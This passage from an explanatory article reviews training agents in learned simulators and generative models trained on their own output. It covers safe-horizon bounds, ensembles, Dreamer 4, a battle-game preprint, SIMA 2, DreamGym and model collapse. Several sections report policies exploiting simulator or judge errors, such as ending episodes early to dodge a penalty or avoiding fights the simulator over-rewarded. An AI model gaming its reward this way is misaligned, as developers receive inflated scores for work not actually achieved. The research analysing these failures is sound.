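The first of these figures is easy to check. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a policy that earns 1 at every step in one model has a value of 11. If the other model gives it a 1% chance at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing forever, its value there is 10. This difference of 1 is the largest possible for any policy when the error is 0.01. For one model to rank policy A above policy B by more than 1 while the other ranks B above A by more than 1, the differences between the models on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible.

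The formula is hard to apply to a learned simulator because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the recordings. A model that predicts the recorded transitions well can still be badly wrong elsewhere. If it is completely wrong about even one action in one state, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 shrinks to two steps. The theorem is more useful for showing how quickly the permissible error shrinks as the horizon grows than for certifying any particular simulator.

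### Short rollouts

One common defence is to stop each rollout before the model's errors build up. Janner and colleagues started rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment and continued them for only a few steps. They used many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, so practice kept returning to real situations.

The theory in "When to Trust Your Model" initially gave little support for using a model at all. The paper proves a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its imagined return, and this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon. For a discount factor of 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a model error of 0.01, the limit is at least 198, even though no policy can earn more than 100. A second limit, for short rollouts, was so pessimistic that the best rollout length under it was zero. The paper justifies longer rollouts by measuring how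 well the model predicted the results of policies close to the one that had collected its data.

The resulting method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best methods that learn without a model. Besides short rollouts, the method relied on continued collection of real data and on an ensemble of models, one of which was chosen at random to predict each step. Because the choice was random, a trick that worked in only one model would often fail.

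A short rollout also leaves out the rewards that come after it ends, so the policy needs a learned estimate of them, and that estimate can be wrong too. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) addresses both problems with a planner that looks only three steps ahead and lowers a plan's score where several estimates of later reward disagree. The planner carries out the first action and then plans again from the state the agent actually reached, so an error in one prediction doesn't carry over to the next plan.

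### Penalties for disagreement

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also be a sign that their predictions are unreliable. The models learn from the same recordings, or different samples of them, but start from different random parameters. They usually agree where data are plentiful and often disagree where data are thin. In an approach researchers call pessimism, training can subtract this disagreement from the reward, which tends to lower the policy's reward in unfamiliar situations.

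But the disagreement is an internal signal, because it comes entirely from the models' own predictions. If every model makes the same error, their predictions agree and the penalty is small. This can easily happen when the recordings have a gap, since all the models learn from the same recordings and may fill the gap in the same way. For example, several simulators trained on recordings without any falls may all predict that the robot stays upright, much as copies of KataGo all misjudged rings.

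Singh tested how well disagreement among the simulators' five predictors tracked real errors in predictions of the robot's motion. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps (1 is a perfect ranking), but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if disagreement had measured uncertainty correctly. The predictors shared most of their network, which is known to reduce disagreement, so fully separate models might do better.

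Adding the penalty did not solve the problem in Singh's rebuilt simulator, where one policy trained with it stood still and another fell in every episode. In a later simulator, which Singh trained on 6 million transitions from the physics program, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode immediately. Singh attributes part of that simulator's poor performance to two mistakes in how it was trained, so the result can't be used to judge pessimism in general. The result does show that a penalty changes which behavior training rewards, and that a policy can find an unwanted way to avoid the penalty.

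Even a well-tuned penalty discourages good unfamiliar actions along with bad ones. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using disagreement between models to decide where to ask for help instead. The method selects imagined rollouts that start where the models disagree and asks a person which of two looks more physically realistic. A person who doesn't know how to solve a maze can still see that an agent has walked through a wall. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgments raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, the judgments came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people, and the experiment measured how accurate the predictions were, not how well policies performed. The method would also ask few questions about an error that all the models share.

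### Fresh real data

The most direct defence is to run the policy in the real environment. A policy that has learned to exploit an error will go where the model is wrong, and a real trial records what actually happens there. Retraining the model on that record removes the false reward. Researchers had to train a separate adversary to expose the weakness in KataGo, a Go program, but here the policy itself exposes the model's errors, provided researchers run it outside the simulator.

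Ha and Schmidhuber recommended alternating between real trials and imagined practice for tasks harder than their own, because an agent acting at random never reaches the later parts of a difficult task. Later systems often do this. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DayDreamer updates its world model continually while robots collect new experience with the latest policy. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes much the same approach for a ten-hero video game. The third version of Dreamer, a family of agents that practise in world models, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, but those steps took place in the actual game, and the experience from them kept correcting the model.

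Each correction applies mainly to the places the policy has just visited. The next version of the policy may find another error elsewhere, so one round of real data is rarely enough. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes searching for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, then training the simulator to reduce that difference. But real trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. A developer of self-driving cars cannot collect thousands of near-collisions to find the simulator's errors.

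### Diamonds without playing the game

Some policies do succeed at the real task after training only in a learned simulator. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play the game during training. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond because they must first gather materials and make a series of tools.

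Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,541 hours of video of hired Minecraft players, with their recorded mouse and keyboard actions and labels for events in the game. The agent first learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards from the event labels. It then improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The agent received no new information about Minecraft during this last stage, and learned predictions supplied both the world and the rewards. The argument against self-judging loops therefore implies that the policy would exploit the model's errors.

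The researchers tested the finished agent in 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent adapted from Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after imagined practice than after imitation alone, with larger gains for harder items. These gains were measured in the real game, so they can't be artifacts of the simulator.

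Several design choices probably limited how much the policy exploited the model's errors. Imagined rollouts started from recorded situations, and training penalised the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players. The update depended only on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an error that produced an enormous predicted reward had no more influence than one that produced a slightly better result than expected. The team also trained the world model's predictions on a uniform sample of play, without favouring successful clips, to stop it from predicting success too often.

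The simulator still contains clear errors. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, but it retains only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. For ε = 1, the safe-horizon formula would require a worst-case error no larger than about 0.000009, or one in 110,000. The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes a finite number of states, but a simulator with these inventory errors surely falls far short of that standard. An imperfect model can evidently train a better policy even when its errors are far too large for the mathematical guarantee to apply.

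The players' recordings covered many of the situations the agent needed to handle, and the penalty kept its behaviour close to theirs. Singh's rebuilt simulators learned from 200 seconds of flawless walking, which included no examples of falls for a policy to learn from.

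## Agents trained in generated worlds and measured outside them

Dreamer 4's imagined practice started from recorded situations and stayed close to human play. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, a preprint from October 2026, Jordy Kieto gave a policy much more freedom. The policy practised only in a learned simulator, for long stretches, and Kieto counted its wins in the real game. He used recordings of the real game to train the simulator and results from it to choose which version of the policy to keep, but he never trained the policy on rewards from the real game.

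### A battle game with ten heroes

In the game, two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers advance along the lanes, and towers guard them. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, and a game without a winner after 6,000 ticks (time steps) counts as not won. One policy controls all five heroes on a team. Its opponent is PufferNet, a policy distributed with the game.

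The simulator tracks 206 units, including heroes, soldiers and towers, and predicts each one's position, health and other properties at the next tick. It was first trained on 2,000 games played by PufferNet, scripted programs and random players. Hand-written rules govern a few things, such as when new soldiers appear, while the model learned how units move, fight, heal and die, and how towers fall. Each imagined episode eventually lasted 1,400 ticks, whereas agents like Dreamer usually imagine 15 to 20 steps. In the simulator, the policy practised against a copy of PufferNet, the same opponent it later met in the real game.

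A fixed formula rewarded simulated events such as damaging towers, killing enemy heroes and collecting experience points, which make a hero stronger. This formula was the judge, but it could only score what the simulator predicted.

### From no wins to 70%

Each game has a seed, a number that fixes its random events. Kieto used some seeds to choose between versions of the policy and held out others for reporting results. One policy won 45% of games on the selection seeds but only 34% on the held-out ones. The table gives win rates on held-out seeds, with the policy always playing from the more favourable side of the map.

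| Change at each step | Real games won |
|---|---|
| Practice in the simulator with short episodes and the game's usual rewards | 0% |
| Longer episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| Several machines training the policy together | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, and extra rewards for progress towards a win | 33.7% |
| Continual retraining of the simulator on the policy's latest real games | 53.0% |
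| No penalty for dying, and a new penalty for straying from the best version so far | 70.2% |

The last figure comes from 421 wins in 600 games (95% confidence interval 66% to 74%). The steps were separate experiments of different lengths, so the gaps between them only roughly measure what each change contributed. The largest gain came with the cut in the reward for experience, of which the simulator gave too much.

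### A collapse that simulated scores missed

Before the final step, further training kept ruining the policy. Two runs repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. They needed nine restarts in total. One run's learning rate was a sixth of the other's, which made each update smaller, but it collapsed after about as many updates.

During the slower run's collapse, the correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Simulated deaths, simulated tower falls and the randomness of the policy's choices were little better as warnings. But in the real game, the correlation with wins was 0.84 for kills and 0.82 for deaths. Kills, deaths and wins fell together because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The reward formula penalised deaths, and the simulator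 over-rewarded experience that heroes could collect safely, so avoiding fights scored well in the simulator even though it didn't win real games.

These correlations come from a single collapse, so their exact values shouldn't be given much weight. Still, a developer who watched only the simulator would have had little warning. Even the number of real deaths would have misled a developer who didn't also count wins, because a fall in deaths normally looks like progress.

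Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for dying and adding a penalty when the policy's action probabilities differed greatly from those of the best version so far, called the "anchor". A new version replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh seeds. In single trials from the same starting policy, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and adding the anchor penalty prevented it. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty with a fixed reference policy, whereas Kieto updated the anchor according to wins in the real game.

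### Errors where the policy went

The original simulator predicted about the right number of tower falls in games like those it had learned from. To test it on games played by the policy, Kieto recorded 100 new ones after saving every simulator in the comparison, so no simulator had trained on them. Each simulator started from a moment in a recorded game and received the actions the heroes took from there, so any difference from the recording was the simulator's error.

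On these games, the original simulator predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls. This error favoured the policy, which earned rewards when enemy towers fell. After 200 ticks, the simulator's predictions of hero and tower health were worse than a forecast that nothing would change. Retraining the simulator on the policy's own games reduced its predicted tower falls to 1.16 times the real number and the typical error in a hero's position from 22.8 map squares to 9.7.

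To test whether this repair improved the policy, Kieto froze the original simulator and a retrained one, then trained the 53% policy in each for 40 updates, with two runs per simulator. The policies won 49.0% of real games after practice in the original simulator and 58.2% after practice in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). Practice in the original simulator therefore did not measurably improve a policy that was already winning half its games.

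No similar control isolates the cause of the other 12 points, from 58.2% to the final 70.2%. The full loop also used more computing power, ran for more updates, kept refreshing the simulator and moved the anchor as the policy improved, and any of these could have contributed.

### How the simulator's gaps matched the policy's habits

Kieto also compared individual kinds of event in the simulator with the policy's behaviour in 20 real games.

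| Event | Simulated events per real event | Final policy in real games | PufferNet in real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 9.95 enemy towers destroyed per game | 6.2 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 7% of kills follow a stun | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | 0.13 allies reached per heal | 0.83 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 |

The ratio for tower falls is lower than 1.16 here because this test used shorter stretches of play.

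A stun briefly stops an enemy from acting, which makes it easier to kill. The simulator produced few stuns and almost none at the right moment, so the policy had little chance to learn how useful they are. The number of heals was nearly right, but only 3% of simulated heals matched the timing of a real one. Heroes in the simulator survived many fights that would have killed them in the real game, and the policy took fights it should have avoided. The policy won mainly by spreading its heroes across the map and wearing down towers. At least three of its heroes were close together only 9% of the time, compared with 54% for PufferNet.

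Kieto concludes that a policy can become only as competent at each part of the game as the simulator is accurate about it. The match is striking, but nobody has tested the cause by, for example, correcting the stuns and checking whether the policy starts to use them. Some facts fit the conclusion poorly. The simulator produced twice as many uses of heroes' abilities as the real game, yet the policy used them at a normal rate. The policy also had much the same style before the simulator was retrained. The earlier policy died about as often, 29 times per game compared with 31, which counts against the missing death penalty as an alternative explanation for the many deaths.

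### Limits of the battle-game result

The policy doesn't play better than PufferNet. When PufferNet played against itself, the favourable side won all 300 games, in less than half the time the policy needed. Neither the policy nor PufferNet won any games from the other side. The favourable side doesn't guarantee a win, since an untrained policy lost or timed out in all 300 of its games there.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used one opponent and single runs of the full loop. The final policy scored 71.0% on the held-out seeds, where it was the best of 13 policies Kieto tested. Picking the best of 13 could have inflated that score, but the policy still scored 69.3% on a second, untouched set of seeds.

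The method saved little real play. It used about 46,000 real games, about 38,000 of them to choose between versions. Kieto suggests that a few games per update might be enough if developers tracked kills and deaths, which were good indicators during the collapse, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When one family of models builds the task and marks it

Large pretrained models let developers automate more of the loop. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, plays video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and learned mostly from recordings of human players. In the self-improvement experiments in *SIMA 2* (2025), one Gemini model set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and gave a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 counted as success. SIMA 2 then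 trained on its scored attempts. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions beforehand to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

SIMA 2 did some of this practice in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an explorable world from a text description or an image. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, though it had not practised in those scenes.

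All the reported gains in Genie 3 are increases in the Gemini judge's scores. The natural scenes test whether the learned behaviour carries over to new places, but not whether the judge scores it correctly. If the judge gave credit for walking purposefully towards anything red, the agent could learn to do that in cities and earn the same undeserved credit in forests. An ordinary game has internal data that can confirm whether a player picked up an object, but here the judge had only video. The researchers collected five human ratings per video for other tasks in the paper, but they report none for the Genie 3 gains. They also report no test of whether the practice improved the agent in an ordinary game.

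The evidence from ASKA, a commercial game about building a Viking village, is stronger. SIMA 2 had not trained on ASKA before the self-improvement experiment. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed the threshold on all of them, with a higher average score than experienced human players. The Gemini judge also supplied these scores, including those for the humans. However, the researchers then gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game's sequence of tools and buildings, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. ASKA's own rules determine whether a shelter gets built, so a lenient judge couldn't have produced this result. Because people chose the instructions, the test measured the agent's ability to carry out the steps, not to plan them.

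### Model judges tested on robots

A model can also act as judge during training while a real environment measures the result. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained robot policies in a simulator that generates video, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that interprets images, judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. On real robots, these policies beat ones trained in a conventional software simulator on three of four tasks. GPT-4o's mistakes could have affected what the policies learned, but they couldn't inflate the success rates measured on the robots.

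*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) indicates more directly how much the judge matters. It compared imagined practice, scored by a vision-language model, with practice in a conventional simulator that detects success exactly. Imagined practice produced a 52.3% success rate, while simulator practice produced 47.9% after about 500 episodes and 58.8% after about 2,500. On one group of tasks, the vision-language model judged success less accurately, which limited the policy's improvement.

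These simulators also need recordings of failure. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot handle objects largely unsupervised, sometimes overnight, and trained a video simulator on everything that happened. They compared a simulator trained on six hours of this play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, which mostly show successful actions. On a measure of visual error, the simulator trained on play was about 2% better at predicting successful actions and 18% better at predicting missed grasps. Practice in a simulator trained on play raised policies' real-world success rates by up to 65%.

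### DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system for training agents on tasks such as shopping on a website. A language model reads the task, the history and the agent's latest action, then describes what the agent would see next. The same model determines whether the agent has completed the task, which earns a reward of 1, and writes new tasks by varying old ones.

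DreamGym chooses which tasks to vary by measuring how much the rewards differ across several attempts at each task. This variance is largest when half the attempts succeed, so the method favours tasks of medium difficulty. But the model that generates the training world also assigns the rewards. If it rewards attempts at a task almost at random, that task will also have high variance, and the method could select it because of unreliable rewards rather than useful difficulty.

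The trained agents were then tested on three benchmarks whose own software, not DreamGym, judges whether a task succeeded. WebShop is a simulated online store, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The table gives the range of success rates for three agents trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

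| Benchmark | 80,000 steps in the benchmark environment | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 steps in the benchmark environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62–66% | 59–68% | 71–75% |
| ALFWorld | 65–80% | 62–71% | 65–82% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6–7% | 9–13% | 10–14% |

Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as matching ordinary training on WebShop and ALFWorld. When a second algorithm they tested is included, DreamGym alone did worse than ordinary training in 10 of 12 comparisons, and it scored about four points lower on average across all 12. That is still a good result for agents that did all their reinforcement learning in a simulated world with a simulated judge. Adding 5,000 real steps to DreamGym training produced better results than 80,000 real steps alone in nine of the 12 comparisons.

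The WebArena result needs more caution. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for DreamGym alone. The abstract's claim that DreamGym improves performance by more than 30% is true only as a relative gain. For the smallest agent trained with GRPO, the rate rose from 7.3% to 13.3%, or from 12 tasks to 22. The comparison also favours DreamGym, because the researchers could run only four real sessions at a time, and some failed or received the wrong score.

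DreamGym also relied on real data. Its model had already learned from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts per benchmark, or roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at the paper's estimate of about ten steps per attempt. The results table leaves these out and lists zero real steps for training in DreamGym. Such recordings are easy to reuse, but they provide a lot of outside information.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often DreamGym's verdicts agreed with those of the benchmarks. They had GPT-4o grade 100 simulated attempts for qualities such as consistency, but this check also relies on a model's judgment. They also prove a lower bound on the real improvement, but it is too pessimistic to be of much practical use, like the limit that Janner and colleagues proved. The evidence that DreamGym works therefore comes from the benchmarks.

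### Larger simulators and a thin stream of real results

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models as simulators on 400 examples from 167 environments and found that they were much less accurate when an action changed the environment's state than when it did not. For instance, after an agent cancels a booking, a simulated page might still show it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a related failure, "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data and the simulated responses depart from anything a real environment would produce.

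The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines and phone apps. The team reports that agents improved more on outside benchmarks when they trained with these simulations than when they trained in real environments alone. One reason it gives is that researchers can control the simulator, for example by having it return incomplete search results so that the agent must keep looking. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model for predicting a next state close in meaning to the one that actually followed. In its experiments, this reward was harder to exploit than one based on a language model's verdict.

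Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, keep checking the simulator while the agent trains. Their agents write code for tasks such as building a predictive model from a dataset. Running each solution to score it is slow, so a language model of the same type as the agent reads the code and predicts its score. Yang and colleagues divide the prediction into three parts:

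predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many predictions, but bias does not. The paper's first theorem bounds how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. One term in the bound shrinks with more training, and another, which includes the noise, shrinks with smaller updates. The bias term is proportional to the square of the largest bias, and neither change reduces it. Further training on predicted scores therefore cannot bring the bound below the bias term, though an agent may do better than the bound guarantees.

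To reduce the bias, the method runs about 10% of the groups of solutions and compares their true scores with the predicted ones. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.9 average 0.6 when run, the method learns to replace 0.9 with about 0.6. It updates this correction throughout training. It also gives extra weight to the groups it has run, and this weight grows as the corrected predictions get worse. At the end of a warm-up phase, each of these groups counts twice, so 10% of the groups carry about 18% of the weight. If the squared prediction error then grew tenfold, they would carry 55%.

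The correction can stretch or compress the scale of scores, but by design it never puts a lower prediction above a higher one. If the simulator ranks a flawed solution above a sound one, the correction can at best score them equally. Only running solutions can show that the sound one is better. But the solutions that the method runs come from the current agent, so a trick that becomes common during training should soon appear among them.

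Yang and colleagues report that training ran three to four times faster and that the resulting agents did better than those from standard reinforcement learning. They also report that their agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters beat open models with 48 billion and 120 billion on held-out benchmarks. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is more informative about the simulator, because the larger models differ from the trained agents in many other ways.

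## Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model learns patterns in its training data and produces new examples of the same kind, such as text or images. Those outputs can train a successor, whose outputs can train the next model, and so on. Developers may create this loop unintentionally, since data scraped from the web increasingly includes the outputs of earlier models.

Unlike the policies trained in games and simulators, which received rewards, well designed or not, for some behaviours over others, each generative model here learns to imitate the previous model's output without any evaluation of that output. Errors still build up, because each model learns from a limited sample and reproduces its chance features. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

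### A bell curve copied a hundred times

The simplest case is a model that learns only the mean and variance of a bell curve, or Gaussian. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation repeats three steps.

1. Draw n samples from the current curve.
2. Set the new mean to the average of the samples.
3. Set the new variance to the samples' average squared distance from that new mean.

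This is a maximum likelihood fit, meaning that it picks the curve under which the samples are most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance. If the current variance is σ², the samples' average squared distance from the current mean is σ² in expectation. But step 3 measures distance from the new mean, which lies in the middle of the samples and differs from the current mean by a random amount with variance σ²/n. The samples are closer to their own middle by exactly this amount, so the expected new variance is

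σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

Each generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that keep much more of their variance pull this average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

The mean also drifts, because each generation's samples centre on the previous generation's mean. After t generations, its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]. After 100 generations this is 0.63σ², a typical error of 0.8σ, while the curve itself has narrowed.

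Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in step 3 removes the underestimate on average but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this unlimited growth comes entirely from the wandering mean, since the shrinking variance adds only a bounded amount.

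### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model records how often each kind of document appears in a sample of 1,000. A kind that makes up 1% of the source has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missing from the sample, while a kind that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance. If a kind is missing, the fitted model gives it a probability of zero, so no later generation can produce it.

If the process continues long enough, only one kind of document remains. The same would happen in the coin example, where simulated tosses confirmed a false belief in 70% heads, if the system kept refitting that belief to a limited number of simulated tosses. The belief would drift until the coin always landed heads or always landed tails.

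Unlike a frequency table, a neural network can give some probability to things it has never seen, so a case missing from its training data may come back. But Shumailov and colleagues note that this also lets it give probability to things that never occur in the original data.

Counting the outputs in a rare category may not reveal that the category is being lost. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained a clothing-image generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise in the recycled images can cause this by leading the classifier to label other items as bags while making the real bags less typical.

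### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on this dataset. The researchers continued to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

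OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on held-out real Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

When later generations received none of the original data, the paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means an increase, since perplexity started at 34. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from a graph in the 2023 preprint, describe perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, or about 38 to 51. On either reading, the later models still did much better than the original OPT-125m, so they had learned something useful from generated text. When each generation also received a random 10% of the real articles, the models deteriorated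 only slightly.

More of the generated text became highly predictable to the first model, while some became so strange that the first model would almost never have written it. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers tried discouraging repetition, but perplexity then rose to about twice the original.

Generating the text with beam search probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so rare wording had little chance of reaching the next model's training data.

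### Keeping the original data

In the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this replacement with accumulation, in which developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the original "real" data was not written by humans.

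The first GPT-2 model, with 9 million parameters, had a log loss of 1.82 on held-out stories. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.74 at the fourth generation, a slight improvement that may reflect longer training on a larger dataset. Dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference between accumulation and replacement, because an entirely generated dataset of the same size gave a loss of 2.18. Choosing more predictable text raised the loss with replacement to 9.85 by the tenth generation, which supports the concern about beam search.

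A face generator's error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear from its pictures.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number y from inputs x by giving each input a weight. Let w* be the true weights. The first model learns from T real examples with random noise in their y values, so it learns w* + e₁, where e₁ is the error from that noise. It then generates new y values for the same inputs, with fresh noise that would add an error e₂ to any model fitted to them.

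With accumulation, half of the second dataset is original and points to w* + e₁. The other half comes from the first model and points to w* + e₁ + e₂. Fitting both halves together gives their average:

w* + e₁ + e₂/2.

The same calculation for the third model gives w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3, and the pattern continues. Generation i supplies only 1/i of the data when it first enters, so its noise has a weight of 1/i. Expected error depends on the square of that weight, and independent noise terms add up without cancelling or reinforcing one another on average. After n generations, the expected squared error is therefore

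[σ²d/(T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where σ² is now the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs. The first factor is the error of the first model. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. With replacement, every generation's noise keeps its full weight, so the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + … and equals n. If developers replace the data but generate a larger dataset each time, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit.

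| Error as a multiple of the first model's | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with ever larger generated datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep the original data and add to it | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits new errors but never removes the first one, e₁, which keeps its full weight in every generation because each later model learns it and reproduces it in its output. The original data can't correct this error because their noise caused it. A bounded error eases the worry about collapse, but it does not mean that the loop learns anything more about w*.

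Accumulation is the more realistic description of training on web data, because older data remains available as new data is added. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers also filter what they collect and may train on only part of it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that error appeared to stabilise in experiments that sampled a fixed amount from an accumulating pool, but that nobody had proved it would. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its latest outputs and discarding earlier data is much closer to replacement. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

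### How much new real data is enough

Removing the first model's error requires new real data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study the Gaussian case with accumulation when each new batch mixes real and generated samples that the training process can't tell apart. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the real share of each batch stays fixed at any level above zero. With batches of constant size, the share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A decline like 1/ln t, where t is the number of rounds, is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast.

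However, convergence can be impractically slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. If more than half is generated, the error falls much more slowly.

| Generated share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
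| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

At 99%, then, the theorem's guarantee of eventual accuracy has little practical value. In their simulation, the error at that share rose by 62% before it began to fall. They also trained an image generator on mixed data. Every mixture containing new real images led to improvement over the first model, but the improvement eventually stopped when the generated share was large.

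*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a diffusion model, a type common in image generation, remained stable in one setting when 90% of each round's data was new and real, though a smaller share might also be enough. The Gaussian results suggest there is no universal threshold at which collapse begins, only a growing need for data.

### What a filter can do

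Developers can also try to remove bad outputs before training on them. Identifying which samples are real would help most when generated samples outnumber real ones. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, when 90% to 95% of a million samples were generated, using only the real ones increased the effective amount of data about a thousandfold. They cite evidence that generated content still can't be detected reliably.

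A verifier instead checks whether each generated sample is good enough to keep. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses regression with a verifier that accepts generated values close to its own predictions. After one round, part of the remaining error comes from random variation and shrinks as more samples are accepted, but the rest comes from the verifier and does not shrink, much like the bias that Yang and colleagues found in predicted scores.

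For example, suppose the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but the verifier uses an incorrect mean of 0.5 and accepts only values within 1 of it. The accepted samples will average about 0.36, however many there are. If each new model learns the average of the accepted samples and keeps the standard deviation at 1, repeated rounds move the mean towards the verifier's incorrect value. The accepted samples also have only 28% of the original variance, so filtering can itself reduce variety. Filters can also be designed to preserve variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) proposes one for diffusion models that selects training images by entropy, a measure of how spread out they are.

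### What counts as collapse

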